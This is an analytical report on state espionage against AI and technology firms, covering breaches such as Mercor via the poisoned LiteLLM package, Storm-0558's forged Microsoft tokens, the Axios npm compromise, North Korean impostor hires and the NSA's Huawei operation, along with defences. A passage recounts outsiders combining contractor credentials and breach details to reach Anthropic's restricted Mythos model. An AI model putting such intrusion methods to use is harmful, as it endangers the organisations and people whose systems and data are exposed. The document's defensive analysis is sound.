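Taiwan and South Korea give special legal protection to technologies they consider essential to the nation. Taiwan can also punish a company that fails to supervise its staff. The case against Tokyo Electron's subsidiary was the first against a company under the National Security Act. It gives other suppliers a reason to check what new recruits bring from their old employers. The suspended fine rewards companies that cooperate, but NT$150 million is small for a large equipment maker.

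Dutch prosecutors used sanctions law against Aksenov, so they did not have to prove that he worked for a Russian intelligence service. Sanctions law makes convictions easier when the recipient is in a country under broad sanctions. It would be less useful against someone who sent files to a company in China, because many kinds of trade with China and technical help to Chinese companies remain legal.

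Long prison sentences may deter engineers from selling secrets, but they do little to deter hackers who stay in China. Sentence lengths also don't closely match the danger to the state. Chen Li-ming got ten years for helping a Japanese supplier win orders, more than three times what Aksenov got for helping someone in Russia during a war.

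## Data vendors and other holders of personal data

Unlike chipmakers, whose secrets are mainly technical, data vendors also hold records about people. Intelligence services were collecting such records long before AI companies had any, and American officials blame China for some of the largest known thefts of them. Criminals appear to have carried out the best-documented break-in at an AI data vendor, the 2026 breach of the American start-up Mercor. The breach shows what a state could gain from such a firm, but it is not evidence that any state has tried to break into one.

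### Why spies want records on millions of people

An intelligence service steals a whole database because it doesn't know in advance which few people in it will interest it.

Records become more useful when analysts join them, for example by matching names and Social Security numbers. A clearance file shows who can see secrets, a credit file shows who is in debt, and an insurance file shows who is ill. Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer who writes for ClearanceJobs, expects Chinese analysts to put people close to insolvency at the top of their lists. He also thinks they can use the combined records to identify who works with whom in an organisation.

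Suppose a hypothetical company has 5,000 engineers, 10 per cent of them hold a security clearance, and 4 per cent of those are badly in debt. That leaves 20 people, few enough for a recruiter to study one by one. Most of them would refuse to spy, so the records save the recruiter time but don't show which of them would agree.

Location data helps a state track people it has already targeted. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*, hostile states use personal data to study Americans' visits to places such as government buildings, clinics and places of worship, to blackmail people, and to intimidate activists and journalists.

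Personnel records can also expose another country's spies. If an American diplomat in Beijing is missing from stolen files on State Department staff, the diplomat may really work for the CIA, which keeps its own files. The CIA reportedly withdrew several officers from Beijing in 2015 because of this risk.

### OPM, Anthem and Equifax

Three American breaches dominate discussion of this motive. The sizes below are from The Cipher Brief.

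| Victim | People affected | Who stands accused |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM), disclosed in 2015 | More than 20 million | Chinese intelligence, according to US officials |
| Anthem, a health insurer, disclosed in 2015 | Nearly 80 million | Members of a hacking group in China, charged in 2019 |
| Equifax, a credit bureau, disclosed in 2017 | About 145 million | Four Chinese army officers, charged in 2020 |

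The OPM files were the most sensitive because applicants for a clearance have to describe their finances, relatives and foreign contacts. Many of the victims were contractors, unsuccessful applicants or family members, although The Cipher Brief describes the victims as federal employees.

The attribution to the Chinese state is most specific in the Equifax case. Prosecutors named the officers and their unit, the Chinese army's 54th Research Institute, and said the hackers ran about 9,000 queries on Equifax's system. The charges have not gone to trial. In the Anthem case, prosecutors did not allege that the accused worked for the Chinese state.

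ClearanceJobs at first judged the Equifax breach to be a financial crime, and changed its view only after the indictment. Early judgements that criminals were responsible for more recent breaches could also be wrong.

Much less is known about what China did with the data. Kozy says Chinese intelligence used records like OPM's to choose further targets, and former American officials have told reporters that China used stolen data to identify undercover CIA officers. Outsiders cannot check these accounts. Burgess is an experienced officer, but his list of uses is an inference about what the data makes possible. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief goes further and presents all three breaches as parts of one Chinese strategy, though its author's company sells secure communications.

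According to Help Net Security's *Pentagon breach exposes personal data of more than 3 million people* (2026), unauthorised users had access to a server at the Pentagon's Defense Manpower Data Center from October 2025 until July 2026. The files covered 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died, and some listed military job specialties alongside Social Security numbers. The Center has not disclosed who the intruders were or whether they copied anything.

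The Center says it has no indication that anyone has misused the data. This is reassuring about fraud, because victims tend to notice it, but a spy who uses a file to choose whom to approach leaves no unusual charge on a bank statement. The year of free credit monitoring that the Center offers would not detect that use either.

### What a data vendor knows

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as leading recruiters of experts for AI training. The experts include programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists. They write difficult questions for a model, grade its answers and correct its mistakes.

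Applicants start with a video interview run by an AI avatar, which assesses their answers and the way they speak. Mercor says it accepts 1 to 2 per cent of applicants. A vendor that accepts so few and keeps every interview holds far more recordings of people it rejected than of people it hired.

A lawsuit accuses Mercor of gathering background checks, monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the results with clients, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. Mercor disputes the claims in the lawsuits against it.

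Vendors also learn a lot about the labs they serve. A lab has to tell contractors what a good answer looks like, so its labelling instructions describe the behaviour it is trying to produce. Evaluation sets, the collections of questions used to test a model, show which abilities the lab is measuring. If a lab suddenly ordered 5,000 graded problems in tax law, the vendor could guess that the lab wanted its next model to be good at tax law.

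### The Mercor breach

The break-in began with LiteLLM, a free program that developers use to connect their software to AI models. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials through an earlier attack on a security scanner, and used them to publish two malicious versions. These searched each machine for passwords and access keys and sent them to the hackers. One version ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

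The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). LiteLLM usually gets 97 million downloads a month, or about 90,000 every 40 minutes, though many of those would be automated repeats and some users would have asked for an older version. The attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, according to an August report (Ofonagoro, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, 2026). In October an unidentified attacker compromised LiteLLM again, using a key that the project had accidentally exposed in May and failed to revoke (Martin, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, 2026).

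Mercor was the first organisation to confirm that TeamPCP's campaign had breached it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken Mercor's data. It was unclear how the gang got the data, but some researchers think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$ (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

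Lapsus$ claims to have about four terabytes:

| Material | Claimed size |
|---|---|
| Video interviews and identity documents | About 3 terabytes |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes |
| User database | 211 gigabytes |

Mercor has not confirmed these figures. The Next Web reports the total as fact, while Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Lapsus$ claimed only hundreds of gigabytes. The samples Lapsus$ published appeared to include workplace messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The gang therefore probably has some real data, but the samples don't show how much.

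A class action alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the leak appears to include people's identity documents and voices, as well as their faces, which are harder to change than a passport.

After the breach, Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, and Anthropic declined to comment. The breach may not have hurt Mercor much. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion, even though it had lost Meta's business because of the breach. If investors care so little about a breach, other vendors have less reason to spend heavily on preventing one.

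### What a state could gain from a data vendor

None of these accounts of the Mercor breach names a state, and there is no well-known case of a state breaking into another AI data vendor. Google's September review listed AI companies among recent victims of state-sponsored groups and extortion gangs, so such a break-in may have happened without becoming public. A state could also have bought Mercor's data, because Lapsus$ reportedly put it up for auction. An intelligence service could bid through an intermediary, and the seller might not know who the buyer was.

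A data vendor's records are unusually good for finding people to recruit as spies. Many contractors are specialists, and Bianet describes some as underemployed or doing evening work on top of a full-time job. A spy who found a defence company's engineer among them would learn that the engineer might want extra money, and would have a recording of the engineer's voice. A vendor is a poor target for a state that wants records on a whole population, because it covers too few people. Equifax held data on more than 3,000 times as many people as the 40,000 in the Mercor lawsuit.

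The labs' instructions would mainly benefit a state with its own AI companies. Graded answers and marking schemes written by doctors or lawyers could help a Chinese lab train its models by reinforcement learning without relying on Claude or GPT to mark answers. But the lab could hire its own experts instead. If 10,000 tasks each took an expert two hours at $80 an hour, they would cost $1.6 million, which a large company can afford. The lab would find it harder to buy information about what a competitor plans to train next.

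The Mercor data has already helped outsiders gain access to something more valuable, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model has strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic was offering it only to selected companies. A few members of a private online forum began using it on the day it was announced in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this, based on documents and an anonymous source. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group combined that person's credentials with details from the Mercor breach to work out where the model was.

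Anthropic said there was no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. The group could use the model but is not known to have copied its weights, and Fortune (2026) reports that it had not used the model for cyberattacks. A foreign intelligence service with the same access might well have used it for them. The incident is better evidence that states would spy on data vendors to reach their customers than that they would do so to collect bulk personal data, because the useful part of the Mercor leak was information about a customer.

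### Chatbot conversations

The labs also hold a large store of personal and company secrets in their logs of what people type into chatbots. In 2023 Samsung banned its staff from using such tools after engineers pasted internal source code into them.

Spies can learn more from a chat log than from a credit file, because people explain their worries and plans in chats. A spy could have a language model search millions of conversations for users who seem to work for a defence company and mention money problems.

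Limits on how much data can leave a lab's network help protect model weights but barely protect chat logs. A person who exchanges 1,000 words a day with a chatbot produces about two megabytes of text in a year. At ten megabits per second, an intruder could copy that text in under two seconds, while a two-terabyte model would take more than 18 days. A lab therefore also has to control who can open the logs.

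### The US rule on bulk data

Since 8 April 2025 the Department of Justice has restricted sales and other transfers of Americans' personal data to six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The department's *Data Security* calls the restrictions "effectively export controls". They apply to deals with those governments, with companies based there or at least half owned by them, and with people who mainly live there.

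The rule covers six types of data and applies once the amount involved over twelve months passes a threshold.

| Data on Americans | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Three related types of biological data, such as data on proteins | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as facial images and voice prints | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
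| Health or financial records | More than 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as names with Social Security numbers | More than 100,000 people |

A dataset that mixes types of data is covered once it passes the lowest threshold for any type in it. Removing names or encrypting the data does not exempt it. No minimum applies to data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government staff, or to location data from listed sensitive areas.

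The rule bans data brokerage (broadly, selling or licensing data) with buyers in the six countries. It also bans deals that give them access to bulk genetic and related biological data, or to samples from which they could derive it. American companies can still hire staff, use suppliers and accept investors from these countries if they meet security requirements that include masking and encrypting data. Many ordinary activities are exempt, including banking, telecoms and some clinical research.

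Mercor's records of names and Social Security numbers for 40,000 people would fall below the threshold for identifiers. But if the files also included the faces or voices of more than 1,000 Americans, they would exceed the lower threshold for biometric data. A vendor with such files could not sell them to a Chinese company, and would have to meet the security requirements before letting a contractor living in China work with them.

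The rule applies less clearly to chatbot logs. It does not cover trade secrets or personal communications, but symptoms and bank details that users type in might count as health or financial data.

A company that breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of up to the greater of $368,136 or twice the value of the deal. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The National Law Review's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule* says private lawyers have begun to cite the rule in privacy suits over website tracking, although it gives individuals no right to sue. Such suits could make companies more careful, but they could also penalize companies for ordinary advertising that has little to do with espionage.

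### If personal data is for sale, why steal it?

The Department of Justice points out that before the rule took effect, a foreign state could legally buy a great deal of data on Americans. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that states would spy to get bulk personal data.

However, the most useful records were never openly for sale. A broker could sell data on a phone's movements, but not the form on which its owner had told the government about debts and foreign relatives. The timing of the Equifax breach also counts against the objection. If the indictment is right, Chinese army officers stole credit files in 2017, when the legal market in personal data had few restrictions.

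The rule also leaves a way around the ban on buying, because an American broker can still sell to a company in a third country if that company promises by contract not to pass the data on to the six countries. A front company could make that promise and break it. The broker would at least have a reason to check who the customer was, and prosecutors would have grounds to bring charges.

Restricting sales of personal data may increase theft, as it may with chips. A ban on selling chipmaking equipment can make stolen chipmaking recipes harder to use, but a ban on selling personal data makes stolen data more valuable without making it harder to use. Firms with large databases may therefore need better security, but the rule's security requirements apply only to those that make restricted deals with the six countries.

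### Collecting less and keeping it apart

A vendor can limit how much personal data could be stolen from it by keeping less. It needs to confirm that contractors are who they claim to be, but it could record the result of the check and delete the passport image. It still needs some details to pay people and report their taxes.

Deleting records sooner reduces what a thief can take in a single break-in. If a vendor interviews applicants at a steady rate and keeps the recordings for three months instead of three years, a thief finds a twelfth as many. Employment law may require a company to keep some hiring records longer, and a vendor that trains its own AI on interviews has a commercial reason to keep them. Such a vendor could still delete the recordings of rejected applicants, which it doesn't need to run its current projects.

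Deciding whether to delete chat logs is harder, because labs use them to detect misuse. Anthropic caught the companies distilling Claude partly by finding repeated prompts across thousands of accounts, which would have been difficult without records of those prompts. Courts can also prevent deletion. In 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. A lab could reduce the risk by keeping only recent logs for security checks, storing them separately from users' names, and letting very few employees match the logs to the names.

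Vendors can also separate their customers' projects by giving each lab its own storage, accounts and encryption keys. Suppose a thief has a 10 per cent chance of stealing any given key. If five projects share one key, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing all five. If each has its own key and the thefts are independent, that chance falls to 0.001 per cent. But the thefts would not be independent if one program could reach every key, and the malware in LiteLLM collected whatever keys it found on a machine. The keys therefore have to be on separate machines, and a contractor who works for two labs should need a different login for each.

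## Cloud and software suppliers and remote hires

The hackers who breached Mercor got in through LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use. States attack cloud and software suppliers because one supplier can give them access to many customers. In 2023 Chinese hackers read email that Microsoft hosted for the US government, and later that year Russian hackers got into Microsoft's own email. In 2026 a group linked to North Korea put malware into a free software package that OpenAI used. North Korea also gets people hired at technology companies under false names, apparently more for the wages than for secrets.

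### One supplier, many customers

A spy with access to a supplier can use it to reach the supplier's customers. An email host keeps its customers' messages on its own servers. An IT contractor has passwords that work on its customers' networks. A software maker can send an update that its customers' computers install automatically, as in the SolarWinds attack.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operation succeeds 5 per cent of the time against an ordinary company and 2 per cent against a well-defended supplier. If a state is interested in 1,000 of the supplier's customers, each attempt on the supplier gives it access to 20 of them on average, compared with 0.05 for an attempt on a single customer. If it wants only three of them, the averages are 0.06 and 0.05, and the supplier is hardly worth the extra effort. Reaching customers through a supplier therefore matters most to a state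 that collects broadly, or that cannot get into a particular customer any other way.

### The stolen key at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government panel with members from industry. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

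When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a short piece of data that proves who they are. It signs the token with a secret key, and its other systems accept any token with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could make its own tokens and did not need anyone's password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the key also work on the email of companies and governments. The hackers could therefore open almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

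The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid for a more expensive licence that recorded access to its mailboxes, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual activity. Customers with cheaper licences did not have those records. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had got the key, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer able to break its encryption. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a file saved during a system crash. It later admitted that it had found no such file, and by March 2024 it still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

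The choice of victims is unusually good evidence of what the group wanted, because almost every mailbox was equally easy to open. Spies' choices normally also depend on what they can reach. The hackers chose people who managed America's relations with China, including staff preparing for the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. Raimondo's department also controlled exports of AI chips, so her email could have been useful to China's AI industry even if it contained no technology. However, the Board did not name all 22 organisations, and the usual 30-day limit on keeping logs may have hidden earlier victims.

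Google, which competes with Microsoft in email, linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, the 2009 attack on Google. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the Aurora group looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it and where companies kept their keys. If Google is right, these hackers have been interested for well over a decade in using one breach to get into other systems.

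### Russian hackers in Microsoft's own email

In late November 2023 the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard, which had also carried out the SolarWinds attack, got into an old test account at Microsoft. It used password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts so that no single account shows many failed logins. The account's permissions let the hackers read the email of some senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024 and found that the hackers had first looked for information about Midnight Blizzard itself (Microsoft, 2024).

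State hackers may spy on a company that tracks them, such as Microsoft, to learn what it has noticed and change their methods. AI labs now do similar work when they ban spies who misuse their models and publish reports about them. Their security teams may therefore attract spies who have no interest in AI research. The seven criteria do not cover this motive well.

By March the hackers had used the stolen email to reach some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems. Some customers had exchanged passwords or other secrets with Microsoft by email, and Microsoft was warning them as it found the messages. The hackers also took Microsoft's correspondence with US federal agencies, according to CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency directive to those agencies.

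In January Microsoft had said there was no evidence that the hackers had reached source code or AI systems. It had to revise the source code claim within about two months. Its March update did not mention AI systems, though it said Microsoft had found no evidence of a breach in the customer-facing systems it hosts. The revision is a reason to be careful with a victim's first account of a break-in, though it does not suggest that the Russians stole any AI.

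### What a cloud company holds for an AI lab

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, and Amazon does the same with Claude. Cloud suppliers like these may have copies of the model weights on their servers, along with customers' questions and the models' answers.

Neither group is known to have reached any model weights at Microsoft. Storm-0558 used forged tokens to get into mailboxes, which are far too small to hold a frontier model but may well contain research ideas, contracts and passwords. If a lab kept its email on Exchange Online in 2023, Storm-0558 could probably have used the stolen key to read it, however good the lab's own security was.

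Using several hosts raises the risk of theft. Suppose three cloud companies each hold a copy of the same weights, and each has a 2 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 6 per cent. Limits on outgoing data protect the weights only if every host applies them.

A thief can also use a stolen cloud account to run AI models. In May 2026 a hacker with one stolen cloud login obtained administrator rights and sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*. The hacker was probably reselling access. A spy could use the same method to run a model that its maker does not offer in the spy's country, and the requests would seem to come from the victim.

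### The Axios package and OpenAI

Axios is a free library that programmers use to send requests over the web. On 31 March 2026, hackers took over a maintainer's account and published two malicious versions, which were available for about three hours. These installed a back door on Windows, Mac and Linux computers, then tried to delete the evidence. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Axios is normally downloaded over 100 million times a week, or about 1.8 million times every three hours. Many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions.

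OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that one of the computers that ran the malicious code was part of the process OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. A signature shows that an app comes from OpenAI, so anyone who stole the signing certificate could have made malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded from the order in which the steps ran that the hackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but it replaced the certificate anyway and told all users to update their Mac apps. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed its intellectual property or its users' data.

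In May another poisoned package, TanStack, infected two OpenAI employees' computers. The malware stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories that the two employees could open. Those repositories also contained signing certificates, so OpenAI had to replace certificates again. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) does not attribute the attack to a state. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun introducing protections that would have blocked the download, but the two computers did not have them yet.

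CrowdStrike's *STARDUST CHOLLIMA Likely Compromises Axios npm Package* attributes the Axios attack with moderate confidence to a North Korean group that CrowdStrike calls Stardust Chollima. The malware pointed to that group, but the servers also had links to Famous Chollima, another North Korean group. Google's researchers and Sophos' *Axios npm package compromised to deploy malware* also blame North Korean hackers who raise money for the regime. North Korea's involvement is therefore more certain than which group carried out the attack.

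The hackers were probably after money. CrowdStrike could not tell whom they had hoped to reach, but Stardust Chollima regularly steals cryptocurrency. Microsoft says the group also seeks technology related to cryptocurrency trading, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI seems to have been one of very many accidental victims. The attack is good evidence that a state's hackers can reach a frontier lab through a supplier, but not that North Korea was after AI.

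### What CrowdStrike's figures count

CrowdStrike (2026) reported in June that China-linked groups made up more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies between April 2025 and March 2026. It also reported that a single North Korean group, Famous Chollima, made up 47 per cent of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against the same sector. In these operations, a person types commands inside the victim's network instead of relying on malware alone. The two percentages can total more than 100 because they are shares of different categories.

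Both figures can be right because CrowdStrike left Famous Chollima out of the first one. TechInformed reports that the group's operations were so numerous that including them would have skewed the data. The table shows the rough effect of including the group, assuming that both figures count the same kind of operation, which they may not.

| Country | Share without Famous Chollima | Rough share with it |
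|---|---|---|
| China | 58.5% | 31% |
| North Korea | 22% | 59% |
| Iran | 14.6% | 8% |
| Russia | 4.9% | 3% |

On this estimate, North Korea replaces China as the top country. CrowdStrike's choice is still defensible, because a false job application is very different from a break-in aimed at a company's secrets. But the 58 per cent figure does not mean that China carries out most state operations against technology companies.

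CrowdStrike's later threat-hunting report also counted automated attacks, and found that Famous Chollima accounted for 44 per cent of all intrusions at technology companies, including those by criminals. In the June figures, criminals accounted for 65 per cent of hands-on operations, so the group's share of the total could not have been more than about 16 per cent. The periods covered by the two reports overlap by nine months, so the new counting method probably explains much of the difference.

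Neither report gives a figure for AI companies. CrowdStrike's technology sector covers hardware, semiconductors, software, and IT services and consulting, so an intrusion at an IT services company that does no AI work could count as much as one at a frontier lab.

CrowdStrike also sells protection against the attacks it counts, and its threat hunters work from data on its customers' systems. It headlined its press release "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", but wrote more cautiously in its summary of the report that AI capabilities were "likely a high-value target" for China. One example in the summary is a Chinese group that targeted technology companies' mail systems, perhaps to read government messages. This is evidence of spying on suppliers to reach other targets, rather than of stealing AI.

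### Remote workers under false names

North Korea's remote workers apply for well-paid technology jobs using stolen or invented identities. CrowdStrike says Famous Chollima uses AI to improve these identities and hides behind front companies in the United States. The group has created fake companies, with websites written by AI, to make its applicants' work histories look real. An employer who hires one of them often sends a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper keeps it switched on so the worker can control it from abroad. Most of the salary goes to the North Korean government.

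The US Justice Department said in June 2025 that North Koreans had got jobs at more than 100 American companies in this way, with helpers in the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan. In one case, prosecutors alleged that participants had opened export-controlled data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In 2024 KnowBe4, a security training company, hired a North Korean for its internal AI team. The applicant had passed a background check and four video interviews, and KnowBe4 noticed the deception only when the new hire's laptop began loading malware. CrowdStrike's public summaries do not name the companies that hired the group's members, so they do not show whether any frontier lab was among them.

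There is fairly good evidence that the main aim is wages. CrowdStrike found that Famous Chollima's primary motive was financial, and describes its activity as "opportunistic and sector-agnostic". It has seen the group operate at healthcare, media and real estate companies as well as technology firms. A spy looking for AI secrets would be more selective. Technology companies may attract these workers simply because they pay well and let people work from home.

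### When a false hire becomes a spy

A North Korean who writes code for an American company and sends the salary to Pyongyang is helping to commit fraud and evade sanctions. That is not espionage, because the government is collecting money rather than information. It becomes espionage when the worker copies secrets for the government or gives its hackers a way into the company.

The FBI warned in January 2025 that North Korean IT workers had used their access to copy proprietary data and help cybercriminals. It can be hard to tell why workers copy data. A worker who threatens to publish stolen code unless the company pays is extorting money for a state, but the state may also keep the code.

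Whether copying files is worthwhile depends partly on the wages it puts at risk. Suppose a worker earns $12,000 a month and expects to keep the job for another ten months, but has a 50 per cent chance of losing it immediately if they copy files. The expected loss is $60,000, so the files have to be worth more than that to the regime. If the job has only a month left, the expected loss falls to $6,000. Workers are therefore most likely to steal when they think they are about to be dismissed.

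A worker at an AI firm might also start spying because the North Korean government asks for something specific. North Korea has no large AI industry, so a worker who can access model weights is a greater concern than one who can read about training methods. The worker could also pass on passwords, which North Korea's hackers already know how to use.

### Suppliers that technology strength would miss

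Axios would score close to zero on technology strength because many programmers could write something similar, but hackers value it because so many companies install it. The same applies to the other free packages that AI labs use, some of which depend on a few volunteers with no security staff. These volunteers may be among the easiest targets in the AI supply chain.

Companies that manage logins, host email or store code for AI labs are also likely targets, as are firms that test models before release, because a spy could use access to them to reach the labs. Recruitment agencies are likely targets too, because one that places contractors at several labs could unknowingly place the same impostor at all of them. To judge a supplier's importance, an outsider could ask what a single stolen account there would give access to.

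This criterion is more useful for identifying types of supplier than for predicting which supplier a state will attack. A large program may rely on hundreds of packages, and hackers may choose the one whose maintainer falls for a trick. The public cases also give only indirect support for applying the criterion to AI. The Chinese hackers who breached Microsoft wanted government email, the Russians began by looking for information about themselves, and the North Koreans probably wanted money. None of them is known to have used a supplier to reach a frontier lab.

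### Defences for suppliers and their customers

A lab first has to find out which suppliers hold its data, run code on its machines or can log in to its systems. It also needs records of what happens to its data at those suppliers. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide basic access logs at no extra charge, so that customers with cheaper licences can also detect intrusions.

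Keys and passwords should expire quickly. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, which would have made it useless to Storm-0558 in 2023. But Microsoft was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning that a key was too old. Automatic replacement, which Microsoft already used for its business customers, is safer and less likely to cause such outages.

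Joyce (2024), who was a member of the Board, says in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that Microsoft has since made a significant effort to repair its basic security. The Russian break-in shows that old systems need attention too. Microsoft could have closed that route by deleting the test account, and a second login step would probably have stopped someone who had only guessed its password.

Companies can protect themselves against poisoned packages by specifying the exact version their computers install and by waiting before they accept a new one. OpenAI's signing process did neither. A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions of Axios, which were online for only three hours.

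Waiting to install a new version is risky when that version repairs a security flaw. In the first half of 2026, CrowdStrike found that 88 per cent of the attacks it examined on flaws with published sample attack code came within 48 hours of publication. A company could let urgent repairs through sooner, but hackers could then label their malware as an urgent repair. It is safer to have someone inspect those updates first and test them on a computer with no valuable keys on it.

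Identity checks at hiring need to confirm that the applicant is the person named on the documents. An ordinary background check may miss an impostor, because a stolen identity can belong to a real person with a clean record. A company can require new employees to collect their laptops in person and show identification, then check that the same person appears on later video calls. It can also look for several work laptops connecting from the same house. These checks should apply to every remote employee and contractor, whatever their nationality or ancestry.

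New remote employees also don't need immediate access to model weights or signing keys. If a company discovers that one of them is working under a false name, it should cut off their access before confronting them, because once they expect to be fired, they have little future pay to lose by stealing.

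## Chinese AI companies as targets of foreign intelligence

Western intelligence agencies also break into technology companies. In March 2014 the New York Times and the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had spied on Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Their evidence was secret NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. No similar spying on Chinese AI companies has been publicly reported. China's government says foreign spies want its AI secrets, and it has restricted travel by some leading researchers. However, it has not named an AI lab as the victim in its best-known accusations of American hacking.

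### The operation against Huawei

The NSA began targeting Huawei in early 2009 and soon got into its client lists and email archive, according to *Report says NSA targeted Chinese tech giant Huawei* (2014). ITPro's *NSA hacked into Huawei servers, according to reports* adds that the agency obtained the source code of various products and information on 1,400 customers. It also read the email of Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, a former army engineer. The agency had "so much data that we don't know what to do with it", according to an NSA document quoted in Inquirer's *US NSA spies on China telcoms giant Huawei*.

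The operation, code-named Shotgiant, aimed partly to find links between Huawei and the Chinese army, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden documents reveal NSA infiltrated servers of Chinese telecom giant*. American officials feared that Huawei would put back doors in its equipment for Chinese spies, Sanger and Perlroth (2014) reported in *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat*. The leaked documents do not show whether the NSA found proof that Huawei was spying, according to an account quoted by the national security blog emptywheel (2014).

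The NSA also wanted to spy on Huawei's customers. Sanger and Perlroth quote a document that reads, "Many of our targets communicate over Huawei-produced products." According to HeraldNet, the agency hoped to enter networks through these products in countries including Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Kenya and Cuba.

The operation therefore fits two criteria, onward access and government and military work. A technology gap is a poor explanation, because American phone companies could buy routers from Cisco and mobile network equipment from Ericsson or Nokia. Huawei's source code would have interested a competitor, but a spy also needs it to find flaws in Huawei's routers.

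This is unusually good evidence of motive because NSA staff wrote down their aims for colleagues. In most of the cases above, the hackers' motives are guesses based on what they took. Only the Stasi's files on East Germany's industrial spying offer similar evidence. But outsiders have seen only a small part of the NSA's files, and the Huawei documents are more than a decade old.

### Spying for security and spying for business

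The US government says it spies on foreign companies for national security and does not pass their secrets to American competitors. Barack Obama's directive PPD-28, issued two months before the Huawei reports, allowed agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the security of the United States or its allies, and prohibited collecting them to give American companies a competitive advantage. Under a footnote, collecting secrets to identify sanctions violations or a government's direction of a company does not count as seeking such an advantage.

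Jack Goldsmith, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, thought the NSA's Huawei operation made the US claim that it does not steal intellectual property to help American firms look like "self-serving hairsplitting", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA Hacks Huawei* (2014). Techdirt's *Leak Shows NSA Breached Huawei's Internal Servers* argued that the operation would probably benefit Cisco even if the NSA never meant it to. The NSA also targeted Chinese banks and the Trade Ministry, according to Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014). Knowing what a trade ministry will concede could help American exporters even if no company saw a stolen document.

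Still, there is no public evidence that the NSA gave Huawei's source code to Cisco, and reading a company's email to learn about an army is different from handing the company's designs to a rival. Goldsmith's charge is stronger as a comment on who benefits from the rule, since a country whose companies already lead gives up little by promising not to steal for them.

China partly accepted the distinction between commercial interests and national security in Xi Jinping's 2015 agreement with Obama on commercial hacking, but Chinese officials now argue that the United States ignores it in AI. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese labs of distilling American models. China's commerce ministry responded that Washington was "binding the interests of individual companies and capital to national security", according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*.

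The distinction is hard to maintain for AI training methods. The NSA could use Huawei's source code itself, but the US government buys its most capable AI models from private companies. To use a stolen training method in a military system, the government would probably have to give it to a company that also sells AI to the public. A method that makes a model better at analysing drone footage may also improve a commercial chatbot.

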